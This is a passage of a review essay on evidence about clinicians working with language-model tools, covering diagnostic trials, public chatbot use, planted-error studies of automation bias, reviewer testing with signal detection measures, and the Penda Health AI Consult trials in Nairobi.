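In the AI-second workflow, Everett and colleagues instructed the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced it anyway. A second opinion is less useful if it partly copies the first. The developer could fix this by running the model on the case before giving it the doctor's answers.

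### A GPT-5 trial in kidney disease

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model on harder cases. In the trial, called REFINe, 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France, each worked through up to ten complex cases. Those in the AI group gave an answer, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5, and could then change their answer. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the participant's top three.

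Doctors' accuracy was 57.5% with GPT-5 and 37.2% without it, while GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. Doctors using GPT-5 did worse than GPT-5 alone partly because they did not always accept its correct suggestions. In 178 cases the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but the doctor's final answer was right in only 85 of them (48%).

GPT-5 seemed to mislead doctors very rarely. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after the doctor saw a wrong suggestion, but the 95% interval for this rate reaches 7.9%. If GPT-5 was right in many of those 69 cases, doctors would also have given in to wrong advice at a higher rate than this, because only wrong suggestions test whether a doctor resists them. Experiments that deliberately show doctors wrong advice test this better.

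REFINe also shows why a trial needs a separate control group. The AI group's first answers were right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the control group. The difference may have been due to chance, or the doctors in the AI group may have tried less hard because they knew a suggestion was coming. A before-and-after comparison would have shown a gain of 32 points with GPT-5, while the randomised comparison shows 20.

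### Advice on real referral questions

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test built from 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. The 2026 version adds a randomised study of 101 generalist doctors. Each wrote management plans for six cases: two with normal references and no AI, two with a chat interface to GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked, including AI.

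Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm, and an automated grader compared each plan with their ratings. The grader agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. The score combines precision, which falls when a plan includes bad actions, and recall, which falls when it leaves out good ones. Both give more weight to actions with serious consequences, so an error that could cause severe harm counts 24 times as much as one that could cause mild harm.

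The doctors scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still lower than leading models working alone. Some never used the AI they were offered. Those who did sent an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left good recommendations from GPT-5.4 out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated that if doctors had added every recommendation GPT-5.4 gave them, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors' own plans and the advice they got from the model. This hypothetical result is evidence only that complementarity was possible.

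Some of the missing recommendations were about counselling and follow-up. A doctor might do these things without writing them in the plan, or regard them as someone else's job. The difference in scores may therefore exaggerate the difference in care.

The models' own mistakes were also mostly omissions. Depending on the model, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, and more than 80% of these errors were failures to recommend something. Doing nothing would have carried this risk in 37% of cases. Omissions make the reviewer's job harder, because a doctor can check a wrong drug on the screen but has to think independently to notice a missing test.

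### A simulated consultation by voice

In most of these trials, doctors work from information that someone else has collected by questioning and examining the patient. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), doctors had to collect the information themselves. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. In a randomly selected subset of the consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

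After adjustment, the doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. The interval around this 12.3-point gain is wide, from 2.7 to 22.6. Assisted consultations took about 11% longer. The assisted doctors' accuracy did not differ significantly from the assistant's own, but the study was too small to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction.

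To get a baseline for automation bias, the researchers also ran the assistant during the unassisted consultations without showing its output. When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it in 29 of the 51 consultations where it was visible (57%) and in 19 of the 47 where it was hidden (40%). So doctors would have made many of the same mistakes without the assistant. The difference may reflect automation bias, but it was not statistically significant.

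Most of the benefit appeared in hard cases. Accuracy was 44 points higher with the assistant in the hardest quarter of cases and 8 points lower in the easiest quarter. These figures probably exaggerate the pattern, because the researchers classed a case as hard if unassisted doctors in the same study had done badly on it. If those doctors did badly by chance, the difference can look like a gain from AI, as it did when Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' skill and benefit on the same X-rays. Cusacovich and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

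### Members of the public using chatbots

The largest drop from a model's own score to its users' score came in a trial with no clinicians. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in everyday medical scenarios. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever they would normally use. Most of the last group used a search engine or went straight to trusted websites, such as the NHS site.

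Given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. In this trial, the chatbots made people worse at working out what might be wrong; the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. The control group was also no worse at choosing an action.

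Information was lost at two points in the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people did not describe all their symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important details. People then had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions people finally listed, 39% were relevant, which is hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

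The models could also be inconsistent. Two people described nearly identical symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was rightly told to get emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. A doctor might have recognised the second answer as dangerous, but most users had no way to tell.

Tests without human participants would not have predicted these failures. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on related medical exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the participants. The simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results across scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. This is a problem for Kulveit and colleagues' proposal to use simulated users as a middle level of testing.

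All three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. A model that asked more questions before answering might reduce the first loss of information, and one that gave a single clear recommendation might reduce the second.

### The average effect across studies

Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025) combined 15 studies that compared doctors with and without a language model. The average improvement in diagnostic accuracy was 0.20 standard deviations. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) reports that an update covering 42 studies up to June 2026 found an improvement of 0.22, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.27.

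An improvement of 0.22 standard deviations would move an average doctor from the 50th percentile of unassisted doctors to about the 59th. Goh and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 16.2 points when they planned their 2024 trial, so the improvement would be about 3.6 points. They designed the trial to detect a difference of 8 points, so it would probably have missed an effect of this size. Its unclear result is therefore compatible with the average.

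The narrow interval describes only the average benefit. A particular hospital's benefit could differ, because results varied considerably with the model and the medical field. Most of the studies were also preprints or took place in simulated settings. The meta-analysis covers only the first of Khosravi and Huo's two gains, because it compares assisted doctors with unassisted ones. On the second, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* that doctors with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone in studies that tested both.

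### Why the results differ

The trials with clinicians differ in several ways. The table shows the adjusted gain where the researchers reported one, and the model's lead over unassisted doctors, both in percentage points.

| Trial | Model | What unassisted doctors could use | Gain from assistance | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4 | Usual references | 2 | 16 |
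| Goh and colleagues, treatment | GPT-4 | Usual references | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4 | Usual references | 7 to 10 | 12 to 15 |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | No references | 20 | 40 |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | GPT-4o assistant | No references | 12 | Unclear |

The two largest gains came from trials in which the unassisted doctors had no references. A doctor who can search UpToDate already has some of what a language model offers, so a trial without such references will make the model look more useful than it would be in a normal clinic. Bentegeac and colleagues list this among the likely reasons for their positive result. Hospitals should give more weight to trials in which the control group had the same resources as the hospital's own doctors.

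The difficulty of the cases also matters. In REFINe, kidney specialists working without help were right only 37% of the time, which left plenty of room to improve. But room to improve can't fully explain how much doctors gain from AI help. In the 2024 diagnostic trial, GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than doctors working without it, and doctors who used it gained about an eighth of that lead. In the treatment trial, its lead was less than half as large, but doctors who used it gained nearly all of it.

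*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) suggests that the contrast between those two trials could come from the task, the available information, the scoring or the way doctors used the model. Scoring is a plausible explanation. On a treatment question with many acceptable answers, a doctor can simply add a good suggestion from GPT-4 to the list. A diagnosis may require the doctor to give up a first idea, and REFINe suggests that doctors do this only about half the time.

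How the output reaches doctors probably matters too. Doctors in the 2024 trial had an ordinary chatbot and had to decide what to ask it. Everett and colleagues used the same vignettes but had the model set out a full assessment in every case, and found a larger gain. The comparison is suggestive, but the trials took place a year apart. Only 16% of doctors in the earlier trial used language models at least weekly, while 33% to 42% of those in the later trial were frequent users of generative AI. In the later trial, the order of work made no clear difference to the total score.

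Training may have a large effect, but the evidence is thin. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues in which doctors in a lower-middle-income country took a course on using AI. Those with a language model then scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without one. This difference shows how much the model helped trained doctors. To measure the effect of the training itself, a trial would have to give the same model to trained and untrained doctors.

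### Do tidy cases and expert prompts flatter the model?

Models that scored highly working alone would probably give worse answers to a busy doctor typing a quick question about a confusing patient. Before the model sees a vignette, a clinician has interviewed the patient, picked out the relevant facts and written them up clearly. The researchers may also have refined the prompt over several versions, as Goh and colleagues did for their diagnostic trial.

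There is good evidence that models do better on tidy cases than in more realistic conditions. In Bean and colleagues' trial, the models' success at naming a relevant condition fell from 95% to around 69% when the facts had to come from users. Cusacovich and colleagues' assistant had only the live conversation to work from, and it was not clearly better than unassisted doctors. Wu and colleagues found that every model did worse when they changed case details that should not have affected the advice. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, in which the models outperformed people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and did so less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

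Tidy cases also help doctors, but probably less than they help models, because a vignette takes away a doctor's chance to ask another question, examine the patient again or notice that someone looks ill. Wu and colleagues' cases were closer to practice because they came from real messages between doctors, and leading models still scored higher than assisted doctors. But the researchers had added missing details to some cases, and doctors could not look up the rest of the patient's record.

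Prompts seem to explain less of the gap. Wu and colleagues gave the models nearly the same instructions as the doctors, apart from the length of the answer. These instructions improved the general-purpose models' performance but worsened that of specialised medical tools, so a carefully written prompt does not always help a model. Everett and colleagues scored the model on the replies that participants received after pasting in the case. The participants wrote no special prompt, although the researchers had customised the model beforehand.

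REFINe provides the clearest test because its participants did not write prompts. They saw a ready-made suggestion from GPT-5. In 93 cases the suggestion was right but the participant's final answer was wrong, so better prompts could not have helped.

The objection is a strong reason not to treat GPT-4's 92% or GPT-5's 77% as a forecast of how either model would perform alone in a clinic. Establishing that would take trials with real patients. The objection explains less well why assisted doctors score lower than the model on the same written cases. At least in REFINe, much of the gap arose because doctors did not recognise or accept a correct answer they had already seen.

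## Experiments that plant wrong model outputs

A good model is rarely wrong, so an ordinary accuracy study contains few cases in which a reviewer could catch an error. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) includes a trial with 5,264 AI-assisted diagnoses. The model was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%), and only those cases can be used to measure how often reviewers catch its errors.

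In 93 of the 120 cases where the model was wrong, the reader's final diagnosis matched the model's, so readers caught at most 27 errors, or 23%. In 81 of the 93, the reader had also been wrong without the model, and in the other 12 the reader had been right. Those 12 are 0.2% of all the assisted diagnoses. But readers can have been right unaided in at most 39 of the 120 cases (the 12 plus the 27), so when the model was wrong and they had been right unaided, they switched to its wrong diagnosis at least 31% of the time.

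Researchers can plant errors to get many more cases in which the model is wrong. They take cases with known answers, attach a wrong output to some of them, and measure the catch rate directly by counting how often the final decision on those cases is still right. If an X-ray model were wrong on 2% of images, a radiologist would have to read about 2,500 images to see 50 errors. If researchers attached a wrong output to one in four images, 200 would be enough.

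### What happens when the output is wrong

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, October 2026) tested 20 radiology residents. Each resident read 15 invented breast imaging reports, written by ChatGPT-4 Turbo and checked by two radiologists, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Every case had one version with a fitting estimate and another with a misleading one, and each resident saw only one of the two.

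In the classic experiment of this kind, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested categories from BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

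The table shows how often readers were right in each experiment. The residents' figures are for choosing the next step in the patient's care.

| Readers | When the output was right (keep rate) | When the output was wrong (catch rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Residents, years 1–3 (2026) | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Residents, years 4–5 (2026) | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Inexperienced radiologists (2023) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
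| Moderately experienced radiologists (2023) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists (2023) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but the senior residents caught nearly all the errors while the very experienced radiologists missed more than half. Much of this difference probably arose because the residents read a description of the findings, which made it fairly easy to spot a risk estimate that didn't fit, whereas the radiologists had to interpret an image. The junior residents' most worrying drop was in cancer cases, from 92% to 48%, although each figure is based on only 25 answers.

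Neither experiment included an unaided reading, so part of each drop may reflect the loss of useful help instead of harm from the wrong output. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) did include unaided readings. Nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

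AI outputs that miss disease can be just as misleading. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. The radiologists also looked at fewer points and for less time, so some may never have seen the evidence that contradicted the AI.

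Language models have a similar effect on diagnosis. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group got unaltered recommendations, while the other got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

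Physicians scored 84.9% with the unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Those given flawed recommendations were also less likely to put the right diagnosis first (76.1% compared with 90.5%). Only half the cases contained errors, so the 14-point overall drop implies a drop of about 28 points on those cases, if the errors didn't affect the others. The effect on physicians who read the wrong advice was probably larger, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

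Physicians may keep following a false output even when they see the results of treatment. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated 60 imaginary patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a new drug. The labels were meaningless, and physicians saw after each decision whether the patient recovered. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating was 0 for both.

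Some of this deference isn't specific to AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy regardless of its label.

### Telling errors apart from overriding more often

A radiologist who distrusts every model output will catch many errors but also reject much good advice. Signal detection theory separates this general readiness to override from the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

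The calculation needs two rates. H is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and F is the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides. For a yes-or-no output such as a flag, H is the catch rate and F is 1 minus the keep rate. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.74) is about 0.64 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer overrides right and wrong outputs equally often, and a higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling them apart. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to override, and a negative c means the reviewer is inclined to override.

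Suppose three radiologists each read 1,000 images, and the model is wrong on 100 of them.

| Radiologist | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | d′ | c | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 860 |
| B | 74 of 100 | 234 of 900 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 740 |
| C | 74 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 884 |

B and C have the same catch rate, but B achieves it by rejecting far more good outputs. B is no better than A at recognising errors. A training course that turned A into B would raise the catch rate by 24 points and lower overall accuracy by 12 points. That could still be worthwhile if most of the extra catches were cancers the model had missed, but the hospital should know that it gave up overall accuracy to get them.

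*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found that people were poor at telling right AI advice from wrong across ten datasets, four of them medical, with more than 41,000 decisions. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, people kept their own answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right. These rates give a d′ of only about 0.4 and a c of about −0.6, so people mostly stuck to what they had already decided. A study that planted only wrong outputs would have measured only the 80% rate, which would have looked like excellent error detection.

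### Building a test of the reviewer

The planted errors should resemble the ones the model makes. For the X-ray tool, the best source is past images that the model got wrong, with its original output. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, from 2021, took this approach with written cases. In 8 of its 16 cases, the AI's list of ten possible diagnoses did not include the right one.

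Researchers who invent errors have more control, but can easily make them too obvious or accidentally right. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues used misleading risk estimates that differed from the appropriate ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, and a subtler error might have fooled the senior residents too. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), experts checked the deliberately scrambled explanations to make sure none described a rare but plausible patient.

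A test of a tool that writes text needs to include omissions as well as false statements. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences in AI-generated clinical notes. The evaluation found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, so a test that planted only invented statements would leave out the more common kind of error. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI-drafted notes, points out that omissions may also be harder to catch. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a 2026 study protocol, adds other types of error, including contradictions between sections and wording vague enough to be unsafe.

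Errors also differ in how much harm they could do. Asgari and colleagues judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect diagnosis or treatment. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians in a pilot rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could cause if left uncorrected. A planted-error test could use the same scale and report a catch rate for each level, because a reviewer who corrects every misspelt drug name but misses half the wrong doses could still have a high average.

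Ideally, each case should appear with a right output for some reviewers and a wrong one for others, as in the residents' experiment, so that the easy cases don't all end up in one condition. The drawback is that real models tend to fail on particular kinds of image, perhaps the hard ones, and a planted error on an easy image is easier to catch. A hospital could test reviewers on both planted errors and the model's own errors, and report the results separately.

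The number of planted errors depends on how precisely the hospital needs to know the catch rate and how much harm a missed error would do. Whatever the number, the test also needs plenty of right outputs, because without them nobody can calculate the keep rate or d′. It should record:

- the reviewer's unaided answer, or the answers of similar reviewers who never see the output
- the final decision on every case, including needless overrides of right outputs
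- whether the reviewer opened the output, and how long the case took
- the reviewer's confidence in the output

Measuring confidence is useful because doubt doesn't always lead to correction. The junior residents had some suspicion of the misleading estimates, giving them a median confidence of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the fitting ones. They still chose the wrong next step more than half the time.

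The measured rate of automation bias also depends on which assessments are counted. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, saw an AI's estimate and could then revise their own. Wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, which the study reports as an automation bias rate of about 7%. But the 560 include assessments where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate must be higher among those where the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong.

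### How the rate of planted errors changes vigilance

In these experiments the AI is wrong far more often than a tool a hospital would buy. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and the share was about half in Qazi and colleagues' trial and the residents' experiment. People who see errors often may start looking for them, so reviewers could catch a smaller share in practice, where errors are rare.

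The best evidence for this comes from research on rare cancers. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal work of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 images in a laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers the group had missed in the clinic.

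The difference arose partly because radiologists were more willing to report cancer in the laboratory. False alarms were 27% there and 20% in the clinic, though that gap could be due to chance. But the figures also give a d′ of 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic, so the radiologists seem to have been better at telling cancer from healthy tissue when cancer was common. The two settings differed in other ways too, and Evans and colleagues could not vary the share of cancers alone, because radiologists would immediately notice if half the patients in a clinic had cancer.

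Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, directly varied how often targets appeared, using volunteers who searched for simple shapes on a screen. They added enough images with a target to raise the share from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, the volunteers found more targets and raised more false alarms, with no convincing improvement in d′. Chen and Howe had hoped to move on to a clinical trial but concluded that they could not recommend one.

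Wrong model outputs differ from rare tumours, so applying these results to reviewers takes some guesswork. If reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare, a radiologist might catch 74% of them in a test full of errors, like B in the table, but only 50% back at work, like A. Comparing d′ instead of catch rates would reduce this problem, but wouldn't remove it if d′ itself falls when errors are rare.

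A hospital could check whether reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer by running the test at two rates, such as one wrong output in 20 and one in four. If the catch rate is much lower when wrong outputs are rarer, the hospital should expect it to fall further in practice. It should also recalculate joint accuracy for the model's real error rate. With the keep and catch rates from Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists would be right 71% of the time when the model is wrong on 30% of cases, and 82% when it is wrong on 2%. Even with these steps, a session of a few hours can't show whether reviewers lose skill after months of use.

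### What raises the catch rate

Clinicians defer more to an AI when they see its answer before forming their own, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, and the effect on physicians was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first. Having reviewers commit to a judgement first therefore probably helps them catch more wrong outputs, but it also leads them to reject good advice, as in Berger and colleagues' 66% result.

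Berger and colleagues propose having a person and the AI each answer alone. If they disagree, a second person who sees neither answer settles it, which is needed in 22% to 49% of cases. This was 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall than giving people the AI's advice, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. The arrangement might suit a hospital that wants the most correct decisions, but a hospital that relies on people to catch the AI's errors should be wary of it.

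**Showing how reliable the output is** has the most direct evidence, from a 2026 randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six written cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. The design was partly the same as Qazi and colleagues', but here both groups got the errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a reliability rating with a traffic light. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

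The interval is wide. Because the trial tested the two cues together, either might account for the gain. The overall score combines cases with right and wrong recommendations, so it doesn't measure how often reviewers caught the wrong ones. The traffic light was based on the average rating of three language models from different families. It will help least when all three make the same mistake as ChatGPT, since the light could then turn green on a wrong answer.

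**Training and warnings.** The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had 20 hours of training and were still misled. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it clearly wasn't enough. A warning may do some good. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an April 2026 experiment with about 200 people, 93% of those told that the AI could make mistakes reported noticing errors, compared with 82% of the others, and the warning reduced how much they adopted the AI's bias. Clinical experience has stronger support than either training or warnings, so a department could assign its senior radiologists to the outputs where an error would do the most harm.

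**Explanations.** Most of the evidence suggests that explanations do little to protect clinicians from wrong model outputs. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians the output of deliberately biased models for hospital patients with breathing failure. This made their diagnoses worse, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce the harm. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, from 2025, found that showing a language model's reasoning did not undo the effect of its biased answers, although the study's estimates were very imprecise.

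*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result. The researchers gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each and left GPT-4's own errors in place. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis without an explanation.

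Step-by-step reasoning probably did not help radiologists catch more errors, though. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they followed GPT-4 in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%), which accounts for some of the gain. A list of five possible diagnoses did worst. When given one, radiologists followed a wrong first choice with a wrong explanation 80% of the time. They seem to have treated the list as a ranking rather than as a set of alternatives to consider.

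The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. The participants were not diagnosing patients, but the remedy is simple. If a radiologist can accept a draft report with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, the hospital should remove the form. More time may also help. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make wrong advice overturn right judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

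### Artificial errors and the ethics of planting them

A fair criticism of these experiments is that they test people in conditions they would never meet in practice. Vinas and colleagues admit that because the disease and drug were invented, their physicians had little information except the AI's label, so trusting it may have been sensible. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment first saw ten correct suggestions in a row, and no patient depended on their answers.

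Some of these features exaggerate the problem, but others understate it. Reviewers are probably more alert when the error rate is high and when they know they are in a study. The model's real errors don't seem to be much easier to catch than planted ones. Readers in the lung pathology trial caught at most 23% of them, close to the 20% to 25% for Dratsch and colleagues' less experienced radiologists. The tasks were very different, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it doesn't suggest that planted errors are unusually hard to catch. It makes sense to test reviewers with the model's real errors on past cases, in the hospital's own software and at its normal pace.

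Another complaint about these experiments is their cost. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources. A set of 200 past images with 50 wrong outputs costs little compared with most reader studies, and a hospital can reuse it with new staff.

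Planting errors in live care is a more serious problem because it can harm patients. If a radiologist accepts a planted all-clear for a patient who has cancer, the hospital has caused a missed diagnosis for the sake of an experiment. No gain in knowledge justifies that when researchers can answer most of the question with simulations and past cases.

A hospital can test reviewers during their normal work without risking a patient's care. Evans and colleagues planted old mammograms under fictitious names and record numbers, and blocked the readings from becoming official reports. The radiologists had consented to the study but did not know which cases were planted, and none reported recognising one. The software showed that a case was planted only if a radiologist tried to enter an abnormal report, so nobody recalled a fictitious patient. Evans and colleagues suggest that the method could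 become part of routine quality checks. Their planted cases did not include wrong AI outputs, but a hospital could insert an old image together with a model's wrong output in the same way.

Planting invented cases suits radiology because radiologists seldom meet the patient. A doctor reviewing an AI-drafted note of their own consultation would notice at once that the patient was invented. The hospital could instead plant an error in a real note and have the software restore the right text before filing it, but a simulated consultation is safer because, if the software failed to restore the text, a false statement would stay in the patient's record.

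## Trials and records from working clinics

Clinicians may treat a model's output differently when a real patient's care depends on it and other patients are waiting. Evidence from real care comes from randomised trials on patients and from the records that clinics keep after adopting a tool.

### A language model that checks notes in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship and often have no specialist to consult. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points in a visit, such as when the officer finishes typing a diagnosis. A green tick means the model flagged no problems, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer can ignore. The officer must acknowledge a red pop-up before continuing, but still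 makes every decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Penda had given the AI tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians read the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. These figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits in the AI group and 35% in the other group, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

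The physicians saw only the notes, so some of the gain may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly more often than expected by chance. OpenAI funded the study, and several OpenAI staff were authors. When Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

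The tool had little effect at first. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Korom and colleagues also tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response on any topic was still red. The software ran silently for clinicians without the tool, so Penda could count the alerts they would have seen. Both groups started at 35–40%. Penda then made the software faster, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to coach others, and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other. A clinic that installed the software without the coaching might therefore not see the same improvement.

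### What the randomised trial found for patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult from April to July 2025, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). *Nature Medicine* published the trial on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

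The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which includes death and symptoms that don't clear up. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of patients in the other group. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw rate was higher with AI and the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the mix of clinics differed between the groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the other group.

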